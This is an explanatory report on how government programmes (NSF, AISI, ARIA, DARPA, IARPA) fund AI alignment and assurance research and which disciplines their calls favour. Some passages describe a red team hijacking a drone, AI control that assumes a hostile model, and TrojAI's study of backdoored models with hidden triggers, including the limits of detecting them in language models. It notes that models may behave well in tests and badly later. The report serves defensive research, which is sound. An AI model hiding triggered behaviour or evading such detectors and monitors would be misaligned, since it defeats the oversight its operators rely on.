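# Government funding of AI alignment research and its choice of disciplines

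## What is government alignment funding, and how does a call choose disciplines?

Government alignment funding is public money for alignment research, which aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and elsewhere have run grant programmes for this research or for work that overlaps with it. They have funded mathematicians, control engineers, economists, cognitive scientists and lawyers, as well as the machine-learning researchers who build and test models.

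The research problem arises because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Developers choose a numerical objective, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model scores well. A good score does not determine how the model will act in a new setting. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body named the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, splits the problem into two questions. The first is how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and the second is how to design a system that does not attempt them. AISI uses the term "AI control" for work on the first question, such as restricting a model's abilities or using another model to monitor it.

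The main programmes are these:

| Programme | Funder | Launch year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023 |
| Safeguarded AI | UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 2024 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | 2024 |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | 2025 |
| The Alignment Project | AISI, with a coalition of public, company and philanthropic funders | 2025 |
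| Fonds d'alignement (alignment fund) | CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | 2025 |

### From call to award

A grant programme starts with a call, a document in which a funder publishes what it will fund, who may apply and how it will judge bids. US agencies call it a solicitation. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for basic research, described the usual academic route in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Applicants sent a project description of up to 15 pages. A programme officer on NSF's staff picked expert reviewers, usually three to ten from outside the agency, who rated each bid on its intellectual merit, its benefit to society and four criteria specific to the programme. After weighing their advice, the officer recommended an award or a refusal to a division director. Only a separate grants officer could commit money. Two private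 partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, contributed money and observed the review, but NSF alone made the decisions.

Applications to AISI's Alignment Project went through two stages. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, bidders first sent an expression of interest with a problem statement of at most 500 words, a list of deliverables, a short budget and up to five earlier research outputs. Research Sponsors, experts AISI assigned to bids, judged these expressions of interest, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Shortlisted teams then spent some weeks reworking their proposals with a sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board chose which to fund. Winners signed a funding agreement, were paid monthly in arrears against milestones, and had to submit a final report.

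AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. The sponsors rejected about seven in eight applications at the short-form stage, before the independent panel met, so they probably influenced the balance of disciplines more than the panel did.

### The terms that choose disciplines

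Funders sometimes state openly which disciplines they want. NSF named the field it wanted in the title of *Formal Methods in the Field* (2022). Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. AISI arranged its priority areas as "discipline-specific questions" and advised readers to skip to their own subject. But funders make much of the choice through terms that look administrative. An invented call makes these terms easier to see.

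A hypothetical science ministry wants to fund research that keeps AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within their instructions. The ministry's computing division runs the call. Only universities may apply, computer scientists review the bids, and each bid must promise a published result. A grant pays up to £300,000, and winners must find their own compute (the processing power used to train or run models). The examples below change one of these terms at a time, keeping the others fixed.

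A call's scope affects which disciplines can apply. Excluding software, for example, rules out groups that would build and test agents but keeps logicians. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, nearly did this in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), its call for the theory part of that programme. ARIA wanted no software there beyond early proof-of-concept code and mathematical work on a computer, and it discouraged approaches that fit poorly with probabilistic or causal modelling. NSF's call covered learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component trained by machine learning, such as a vehicle or a medical device. NSF excluded research on securing these systems against adversaries, which ruled out much of computer security, and projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. AISI used scope to bring fields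 in. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it said it had deliberately picked areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

Suppose the ministry's economics division ran the invented call instead, with the same text and reviewers. Economists would then receive the announcement, and any who were unsure about its scope could phone someone who understood the question. NSF's four contact officers came from three divisions, all within its computing directorate, where an economist or a lawyer had little reason to look.

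If the ministry lets companies and private individuals apply, start-ups and researchers without a university post can bid. NSF took proposals only from US universities and non-profit research bodies. ARIA also accepted individuals, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's own programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists among the winners an independent researcher with a project called "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". In the official grant listing for AISI's call, *The Alignment Project*, the funders welcome people who are "just beginning to explore" the subject. But AISI refused to pay for training and told people hoping to change careers that approval was less likely without evidence of delivered work. AISI's terms therefore favour an established researcher from another field over a newcomer to research.

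Reviewers matter because they decide what counts as a result. Suppose the ministry replaced its computer scientists with control engineers, who design the feedback systems that keep aircraft and power grids steady. Applicants who promised a stability proof would gain an advantage, while those who promised a higher score on a standard test would have to explain why the score matters. NSF's officers reduced this effect by picking experts in the fields that each proposal represented. AISI reduced it by letting each funder in the coalition score bids by its own criteria.

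The evidence a call requires also affects which disciplines take part. If it requires a demonstration on a working agent instead of a published result, a mathematician needs a partner with a laboratory. Funders in this area generally want assurance, which is evidence, by proof or by test, that a system meets its specification in stated conditions. A specification states exactly which of a system's behaviours are acceptable. Funders differ in the evidence they accept. NSF took proof, experiment or both, but returned without review any bid that lacked a labelled section on validation. ARIA asked bidders to define their problem by formal criteria that could in principle be encoded in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step. AISI stated no preference between theory and experiment.

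The maximum grant affects which disciplines can use a call. A grant of £50,000 would pay for some months of a theorist's time, but not for a team that has to build something. NSF offered up to $800,000 for projects without experiments on a real system, but required such experiments for larger grants, which went up to $1.5 million. Duration also affects who can take part. AISI recommended four to six months for the projects it funded directly, and preferred work to start within about two weeks of signature. It made allowances for recruitment and ethics approval, but such a timetable is easiest for people who already have staff and don't need human subjects.

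Finally, the ministry could offer free compute, which would give groups whose ideas need large training runs a reason to apply that they lacked before. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the Alignment Project would offer up to £5 million in cloud credits. NSF's reviewers instead asked whether applicants already had adequate resources, at their own institutions or through collaborators. Compute is separate from model access, which is permission to use a model and ranges from sending it queries to inspecting and changing its parameters. *The Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, includes credits for companies' query services in its description of AISI's offer. These credits pay for queries to a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at a given time and usually built by a large company, but they don't allow researchers to inspect it.

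All of these effects are expectations about how academics respond, not measurements. Real funders set every term of a call at once, so a list of winners rarely shows which term led to the result.

### Six groups of disciplines

CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025) lists eleven research areas, from cryptography to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). This report uses six broader groups, because eleven are too many to compare across programmes and other funders divide the subject differently.

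- Empirical machine learning trains, modifies or tests actual models and learns from the results. Four of CIFAR's areas belong here, among them interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A typical task, which AISI describes in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, is to turn a worry such as deception into a test that researchers can measure.
- Learning theory and statistics ask what a model will learn from given data and how far the lesson will carry. In *Learning Theory*, AISI gives the central worry: a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.
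- Formal methods and control engineering supply proofs about systems and the machinery for keeping them within limits. ARIA's plan included "backup controllers", which take over from an advanced AI system and certifiably keep it safe for a short time ahead.
- Theoretical computer science and mathematics cover complexity theory, cryptography and the abstract algebra of how systems fit together. Complexity theorists, for example, study when a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger solver, a question that bears directly on human oversight.
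- Economics and game theory treat AI systems as strategic agents. AISI asks in *Economic Theory and Game Theory* for incentives and mechanisms that steer such agents towards good outcomes.
- Cognitive science, social science and law study the people and institutions around a system. Developers train models on human judgements, and AISI points out in *Cognitive Science* that the judges have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Most sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or feel its effects, belongs here.

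The borders between the six groups are rough. CIFAR's area on guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward) could go under control engineering or learning theory, and ARIA's theory projects fall under both formal methods and pure mathematics. CIFAR's list has a heading for cognitive science but none for law or for the social sciences outside economics.

### Disciplines named, people funded, methods used

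"The programme supports economists" can mean that the funder named economics in its call, that it paid people trained in economics, or that the people it paid use methods from economics on the project. Often all three are true. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are professors of economics who hold an Alignment Project grant to apply the economics of rules and incentives, a field on AISI's list.

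The three differ in another of AISI's awards, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Silverstein is a theoretical physicist, and the call does not list physics as a separate area. The project concerns optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at what AISI calls "meaningful scale" and check whether the added predictability lets them steer training towards aligned solutions.

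Of the call's headings, learning theory fits that grant best. The grant counts as physics by the lead researcher's training, and much of it is empirical machine learning by method. A funder can recruit from a dozen university departments and still pay mostly for experiments on models, or recruit only computer scientists and pay mostly for proofs. Anyone describing a programme's breadth needs to specify whether they are counting call headings, researchers' training or methods.

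### Alignment, safety, security and trustworthy AI

Funders also use different terms, which makes comparison harder still. AISI and its partners use "alignment" to mean making systems act on our goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. NSF used "safety" in an engineering sense, and Federal News Network reported that the agency wanted to apply to software the principles learned from building bridges and aeroplanes. Yet NSF's list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a good short description of misalignment.

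AISI uses "safety" more broadly. Its Systemic Safety Grants covered society's resilience to AI, and their listed themes include ways to stop vision models from working out where a person is. The funders differ more directly on "security". NSF excluded defence against adversaries, while AISI, in *Grants*, invited bids to its Challenge Fund on protecting AI systems from manipulation, so a proposal outside NSF's scope could fit AISI's call. "Trustworthy AI" is the widest of the four terms. The European Commission's expert group used it in 2019 for a list that includes human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, fairness and environmental well-being.

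The terms also change with politics. AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025, and MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

Searching programme titles for "alignment" would miss NSF's programme, while counting all spending on "safety" would include work on privacy and infrastructure. A sounder test is whether a project aims to help AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. This test includes NSF's programme but excludes AISI's work on hiding people's locations from vision models, although AISI funded that work as safety research.

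## What did defence research agencies fund before public AI safety grants?

US defence and intelligence agencies funded this kind of research years before any public body ran a grant programme for AI safety. They wanted software that attackers can't take over, vehicles that stay within limits while they learn, and models that operators know when to distrust. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran six of the seven programmes below. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran the seventh, TrojAI.

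| Programme | Announced | Main disciplines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) | 2012 | Formal methods, operating systems, avionics, hacking |
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2016 | Machine learning, interface design, psychology |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Formal methods, control engineering, machine learning |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | 2019 | Machine learning, learning theory, computer security |
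| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | 2019 | Machine learning, computer security, statistics |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | 2022 | Machine learning, symbolic reasoning, formal methods |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | 2024 | Mathematics, machine learning |

### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies and government for a few years each. If a manager persuades the agency's leaders that a problem is ready to be worked on, the manager writes the call for proposals, chooses the teams and can redirect or stop their work. NSF's programme officers have less control, because they rely on outside reviews and mostly let grantees follow their own plans.

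The manager splits a programme into phases and sets goals that someone else can check. HACMS had three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the researchers had to hand over working vehicles for testing. The work usually continues after the manager leaves, and HACMS had three managers in turn.

Unlike a small research grant, this arrangement brings disciplines together. A mathematician can win an ordinary grant with a plan for a theorem, but a manager who has promised a helicopter that hackers can't take over needs logicians, operating-system engineers, an aircraft maker and hackers working on the same schedule.

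DARPA became interested in assurance because the armed forces were reluctant to field autonomous machines that nobody could vouch for. DARPA (2020) said that machine-learning systems were inherently unpredictable and lacked the mathematics needed for guarantees, which limited their use in critical defence roles. Existing safety standards did not help much because, as DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains, they were written mainly for human-operated systems and on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service. In DARPA's announcement of the programme, reported by ExecutiveGov, programme manager Sandeep Neema said that using such systems where safety is critical remained "challenging and controversial".

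### HACMS and the red team

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who works on programming languages, started DARPA's HACMS program to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the attackers had a vehicle's full design and source code but no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. The program assumed that the hardware was correct, which kept the problem manageable.

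The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs, one open to everybody on the programme and one open only to people with ties to its maker. The air team had a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* describes the team's work as a US$18 million project lasting four and a half years. The team consisted of NICTA (an Australian research centre), the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, Boeing and the University of Minnesota.

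DARPA first hired professional hackers, a "red team", and gave them six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by members of the project, by 2013 the red team could also have crashed the Little Bird helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

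The air team then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to rule out memory errors, which many attacks exploit. The team also proved that the whole system would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The second proof did not rule out radio jamming, because it covered only messages that arrived. The red team spent another six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter and failed to break in.

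In the second phase, the team made the problem more realistic by adding software they had not verified, since few manufacturers can replace all the software on a vehicle. The added software was a camera application running on Linux, a standard operating system. The team separated it from the critical code with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach). NICTA's researchers had already proved that seL4's code matches its specification, and that a suitably configured seL4 stops a program in one partition from reading or changing data in another without permission.

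This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with administrator rights, as if they had already broken into the camera. After six weeks they had not got out of the partition. In one test they attacked from on board during a flight and wrecked the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

Boeing's engineers applied the method to the Little Bird and did most of the work without verification specialists. They first ran the existing mission software unchanged in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate virtual machines joined by narrow channels. They then rewrote the most critical parts as small separate components and left the camera software isolated.

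In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine course near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack damaged some subsystems, but the flight stayed safe and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA's case study describes an undated in-flight attack with two test pilots on board, so it may refer to a different flight.

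DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in August 2021, and Gernot Heiser (2021), who led the group behind seL4, announced that the hackers had failed to hack it. Heiser was not a neutral witness, but DARPA (2025) also maintained that nobody had yet hacked the system.

The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence, because the same kind of attacker succeeded easily against the old software and failed against the new software despite having better access. DARPA slightly overstates the result when it says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The project members acknowledge that their proofs were only informally connected to the security analysis of the whole vehicle. Ivory protected the flight code against crashes and memory errors but did not prove that the code behaved correctly. The case for the helicopter's security therefore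 rests partly on the tests, which show only what skilled people could not do in six weeks.

### What the proof cost

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code.

Other systems took less work to verify. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took three person-years in all. Fisher and colleagues suggest that part of the difference lies in the specification. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the original did, whereas correct behaviour for a microkernel takes much longer to describe. Fisher and colleagues also cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world, so a funder that wanted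 this work at scale would soon run out of qualified people.

A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs he had found by testing C compilers with random programs. Some were in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, where they occurred in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. The verified middle of the compiler had none of the errors he found in every other compiler.

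Based on these projects, Fisher and colleagues advised building a system and its proof together, and verifying only the code on which everything else depends. Nobody can build a proof alongside a trained neural network in the same way, because training sets the network's parameters and no programmer can choose a version of them that is easier to reason about.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA turned to this difficulty in August 2017. Geospatial World's *DARPA Assured Autonomy seeks to guarantee safety of learning-enabled autonomous systems* reported that the agency wanted to build on recent progress in formal methods and make driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. DARPA asked for "continual assurance" rather than one-time certification. Engineers would gather provisional evidence of safety and correct function when designing a system, then keep checking and revising that evidence as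 the system and its surroundings changed.

Collins Aerospace, into which Rockwell Collins had merged, joined with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, so two members of the HACMS air team continued into the new programme. The four partners planned to write a contract for each component, including the learned ones, stating what it could assume about its inputs and what it had to deliver. They would verify what they could before deployment. For the rest, they would generate monitors to check the vehicle in use, and arrange its parts so that it stayed safe when a learned component failed.

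Suppose a neural network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Engineers can't specify what a painted line looks like in every light, so they can't prove that the network always finds it. They can instead require the aircraft to stay within two metres of the centre, measure its position by some other means, and hand over to a simpler controller when it drifts. The specification then covers the aircraft's position, which they can state exactly, without having to describe what the network should see.

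DARPA spread the money among several such teams. *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, from the non-profit research institute SRI, puts SRI's share at 2.02 million. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) is an entry on the programme from the Pentagon's operational test office, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Such testers would have to accept the new kind of evidence before it affected what the military buys.

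### Explainable AI and its psychologists

DARPA defined success in HACMS and Assured Autonomy as a property of the machine, but in Explainable AI it defined success partly as a property of the user, so it needed psychologists. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective bidders that a psychological model of explanation would be a separate technical area from machine-learning methods.

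DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and was to last four years. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 11 teams built systems that explain their decisions. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed the philosophy and psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure whether an explanation had helped. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

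Its experiments had people do a task under four conditions: with an explainable system that gave no explanations, partial explanations, or full explanations, and with a good ordinary system that could not give any. The ordinary system was included because altering a model to make it explainable may make it less accurate. Without that comparison, evaluators could report a benefit from explanations and miss that the loss in accuracy outweighed it. The evaluators measured how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

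According to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, these studies had involved 12,700 participants by July 2021, most of them working online without supervision. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them could make people do worse. A team at Charles River Analytics found that its subjects formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of an AI and were hard to talk out of them.

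The choice of disciplines changed the result. Psychologists had the methods to check whether people who liked an explanation also understood the system, and often those people did not. A programme staffed only by engineers could easily have measured satisfaction alone and declared success because users liked the explanations.

Explanations also helped engineers improve their systems. A Berkeley team used them to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and raised its accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

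### GARD, TrojAI and hostile opponents

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which DARPA announced in 2019, dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, such as stickers that make a road-sign classifier misread a stop sign. Most defences at the time worked against the attack they were designed for but failed against new ones. DARPA funded theory about which models can resist attack at all, defences against broad classes of attack, and a way to test those defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams. The programme is probably best known for its testing software, including Armory, a platform on which researchers can run standard attacks against a proposed defence.

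TrojAI dealt with sabotage of a model before it reaches its user. An attacker plants a "trojan", or backdoor, and the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A buyer who tests the model without knowing the trigger sees nothing wrong. Alignment researchers similarly worry that a model could behave well in tests and badly later, although in TrojAI a person had planted the bad behaviour deliberately.

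IARPA presented its TrojAI programme to bidders in February 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recount the results with unusual frankness in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The test teams trained collections of clean and sabotaged models and kept some hidden. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, the testers ran them on the hidden models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

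Two methods of detecting trojans emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but a trojan's traces become harder to detect as models grow. Trigger inversion reconstructs the input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power and was arguably the more successful method, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

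Neither method carried over easily from images to language. Detectors often overfitted to a particular test round, and they wrongly flagged clean models that had developed trojan-like shortcuts without tampering. No team found a way to remove a trojan and be sure it was gone. Much of what the teams had built failed on large language models, which were new when the programme was half over. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. They conclude this even though the programme never tested models above about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

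Some findings were more hopeful. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, could detect trojan behaviour, though how well they did depended on how the testers had planted it. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. This is weak support for mixing disciplines, because nearly all the teams came from machine learning and security and differed mostly in method. A better example comes from a joint project with Explainable AI. According to Turek, as of September 2020, a person using an explanation tool from Carnegie Mellon University identified sabotaged image classifiers better than the automated detectors alone.

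### ANSR and AIQ

DARPA's newer programmes again sought guarantees. Neema, who had managed Assured Autonomy, launched ANSR in 2022. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and facts. Engineers can inspect rules and prove things about them, so a system that makes more of its decisions symbolically should be easier to assure. The hard part is then assuring the network that turns camera images into symbols, because a correct rule applied to a misidentified object still gives the wrong action.

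AIQ, a programme from 2024, funds research into mathematics that could predict when an AI system will succeed. A score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures how the system did on those questions, and users have to guess how well it will do on others. AIQ's researchers want guarantees that hold for a whole class of problems. The programme covers general-purpose models as well as vehicles, so it is closer than HACMS to current alignment research.

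Its manager, Patrick Shafto, was another person who brought ideas from an earlier programme. He had led the Rutgers team in Explainable AI. That team used a mathematical theory of teaching to choose the examples that best explain a decision. In one of its studies, radiologists predicted an image classifier's diagnoses of collapsed lung more accurately than they diagnosed the condition themselves.

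### What passed to civilian funders

Fisher's career is the clearest link to the later grants. After HACMS she returned to Tufts University, and she later directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which runs much of the agency's computing research. In November 2025, ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* introduced her as ARIA's incoming chief executive. In it, the director of Safeguarded AI cited HACMS as proof that formally verified software can be secure. ARIA had launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, so her appointment can't explain the programme's emphasis on mathematics, but the director's remark makes it plausible that HACMS may have influenced it.

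ARIA also works like DARPA, the US agency on which the British government modelled it, and gives its programme directors similar freedom to change course. DARPA may play a more direct role in the United States, where the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that it lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of DARPA's influence. NSF's phrase "learning-enabled systems" nearly matches DARPA's 2017 wording, and both agencies wanted evidence that a system stays safe after deployment. NSF may have followed DARPA, but both also drew on the same community of control and verification researchers, who would have used these words with either funder. ARIA's backup controllers closely resemble the fallback arrangements of Assured Autonomy, but control engineers used such arrangements long before either programme.

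HACMS resembles what AISI calls AI control. In its second phase, researchers gave attackers control of one component of a helicopter and designed the rest to withstand them. AI control similarly assumes that a model may be hostile. Security engineers have worked from this kind of assumption for decades, though, so AISI's researchers need not have taken the idea from HACMS.

### The objection from bounded systems

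A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that they matter for today's general-purpose models. A helicopter has a small set of commands and a flight area that a programmer can draw on a map. HACMS could prove that the quadcopter ignores messages without credentials because "message" and "credential" have exact definitions. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by project members, says that the method suits properties that a system's architecture can enforce, and that the returns fall when safety depends on the behaviour of large, complicated components. A general-purpose model is such a component. TrojAI's work on language models also gives the objection some experimental support, because the difficulty grew with the size of the models and the range of inputs.

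The best reply is that HACMS verified the barrier around the dangerous part, not the part itself. The red team controlled everything in the Linux partition, and the proof held without any assumption about what they would do there. An untrusted AI system could run in the same kind of partition, and engineers would need to specify only the channels leading out of it. ARIA adds that AI tools may now write proofs faster and more cheaply, which would reduce the cost that made seL4 exceptional.

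The reply works well where harm has to pass through a channel that someone can check. If an AI system controls a power grid, a verified gate can reject any command that would overload a line, regardless of why the system sent it. The reply works much less well where the permitted output is the danger. The captured camera on the Little Bird could still send false data to the mission computer, so the engineers had to write checks for that data, which they could do because they knew what navigation data should look like. A model that advises a minister or writes a company's software produces text and code that nobody can check so simply, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help until someone can say what they should establish.

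## Which disciplines did the US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program support?

The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) mostly supported control engineers and formal-methods researchers. They worked on robots, vehicles and power grids, for which people can write down safe limits. The program also paid for some machine learning research, including at least three projects on chatbots and other generative AI. NSF's call for proposals allowed a wider mix of disciplines, but its rules help explain why the result was narrower.

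### What applicants had to write

Three divisions of NSF's computing directorate ran the program, covering intelligent systems, the foundations of computing, and computer networks. NSF's social-science directorate took no part. In February 2023 NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years, on about nine awards a year. Each year it could fund up to five Foundation projects, worth at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four Synergy projects, worth at most $1.5 million over four years. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. If all nine grants were at the maximum, Synergy projects would receive $6 million of the $10 million.

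Every bid needed four labelled sections, called Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. Suppose a team wants to build a driverless forklift.

- Under Components, the team names the learned parts, such as a neural network that spots people in a camera image, and explains why they suit the system.
- Under Rationale, it says in plain language what safety means for the whole machine and why it matters. The forklift must never move within a metre of a person, because a collision could kill.
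- The Safety Plan lists the conditions under which this holds, such as a dry floor and people who walk rather than run. It also describes a technique, at least partly automated, for checking how far the forklift meets the requirement.
- Under Validation, the team explains how it will test that technique, first in simulation and then on a forklift, which may be a scale model.

A control engineer could fill in these sections without changing research plans. Control engineers have traditionally defined safety as a set of states that a system never leaves, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. The forklift's one-metre rule defines such a set. Verification researchers also start with a stated property and a list of assumptions, and many engineering laboratories already own a robot or a small vehicle to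 test.

A chatbot researcher would find it harder to write a proposal, because harmful advice has no exact definition and any assumptions about a chatbot's environment are about what people will type. NSF did accept a definition of safety based on experiment, so the researcher could promise a low rate of harmful answers on a large set of test questions. But the researcher would then have to argue that the questions resemble real use, including rare and unpleasant cases.

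NSF's rule on evidence accommodated machine learning more than its emphasis on guarantees suggests. The agency acknowledged that proving a learned component safe for every possible input might be impossible, so researchers would often have to establish safety on data they generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions.

NSF probably received fewer machine-learning applications because it excluded defence against adversaries. Many researchers who study language model failures do so by attacking the models, for instance with prompts that bypass their restrictions. NSF still allowed projects to test systems under hostile conditions. One winning project, at the University of Virginia, had "adversarial" in its title, but the adversary was a program that generates difficult traffic for self-driving cars.

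The Synergy rule was awkward for pure theorists but didn't disadvantage language-model researchers, because a language model is a learning-enabled system and a university can download a small one for free.

### The phrases that invited alignment work

Parts of NSF's call would have been familiar to alignment researchers. NSF's examples of "silent failures" included a system pursuing unintended objectives or reporting unjustified confidence. NSF said that safety might sometimes require interpretability to find behaviour that external tests would miss. It also welcomed methods for directly changing a model's internal logic.

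NSF's wording for the program included "foundational learning-based systems" that others could later apply in many fields, a category that covers large language models. Its examples of these fields included criminal justice, finance, health care and vehicles. The resulting program was narrower than this wording. Two years later, *Science of Safe AI* described it as research on the safety of autonomous systems, with control and robotics as its catalyst.

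Although some passages invited work on interpretability, a proposal on it still had to contain the same four sections. A researcher who wanted to study how a model represents deception, but could not yet state a safety property for a whole system, would have struggled to write the Safety Plan. This requirement probably favoured mature fields over interpretability, a young field whose basic concepts were not yet settled.

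### The awards

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, an average of just under $1 million each. The announcement is undated, but Mallon (2023) reported the same figures on 12 December 2023 in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, so they date from that year.

Less public information is available about the second round. CPS-VO, a website that lists research on computer systems tied to physical equipment, includes two awards to Purdue and Georgia Tech that began in October 2024. The University of Illinois announced a third. There were probably others, since NSF had planned about nine.

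The table sorts these 14 projects into the report's six groups by the main method described in each one's public summary or title. Some first-round summaries are only a sentence long, so the sorting is approximate.

| Group | First round | Second round (known awards) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal methods and control engineering | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Penn; Penn and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Nebraska and Augusta; UCLA and Illinois | Georgia Tech |
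| Empirical machine learning | Wisconsin; Virginia | Purdue; Illinois |
| Learning theory and statistics | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | None |
| Theoretical computer science and mathematics | None certain | None |
| Economics and game theory | None | None |
| Cognitive science, social science and law | None | None |
| Could not be placed | Harvard | None |

Thirteen of the 14 projects could be classified by discipline, eight of them under formal methods and control. The Harvard team promised mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT, but its summary doesn't say whether the mathematics comes from learning theory or theoretical computer science.

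Four of the 11 first-round awards could be classified under more than one discipline. The UCLA and Illinois project set out to verify and enforce constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, so it could count as machine learning instead of formal methods. The Penn project on reinforcement learning combines formal methods with learning theory and robotics. The Virginia project and the three-university project led by Michigan are classified elsewhere but could count as control engineering. Depending on how these four are classified, formal methods and control received between five and nine of the first-round awards.

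*Science of Safe AI* supports the same conclusion from better information. Its organisers brought together investigators from both rounds and report that most came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the field that CPS-VO covers. Their report describes the investigators' backgrounds, while the table describes methods.

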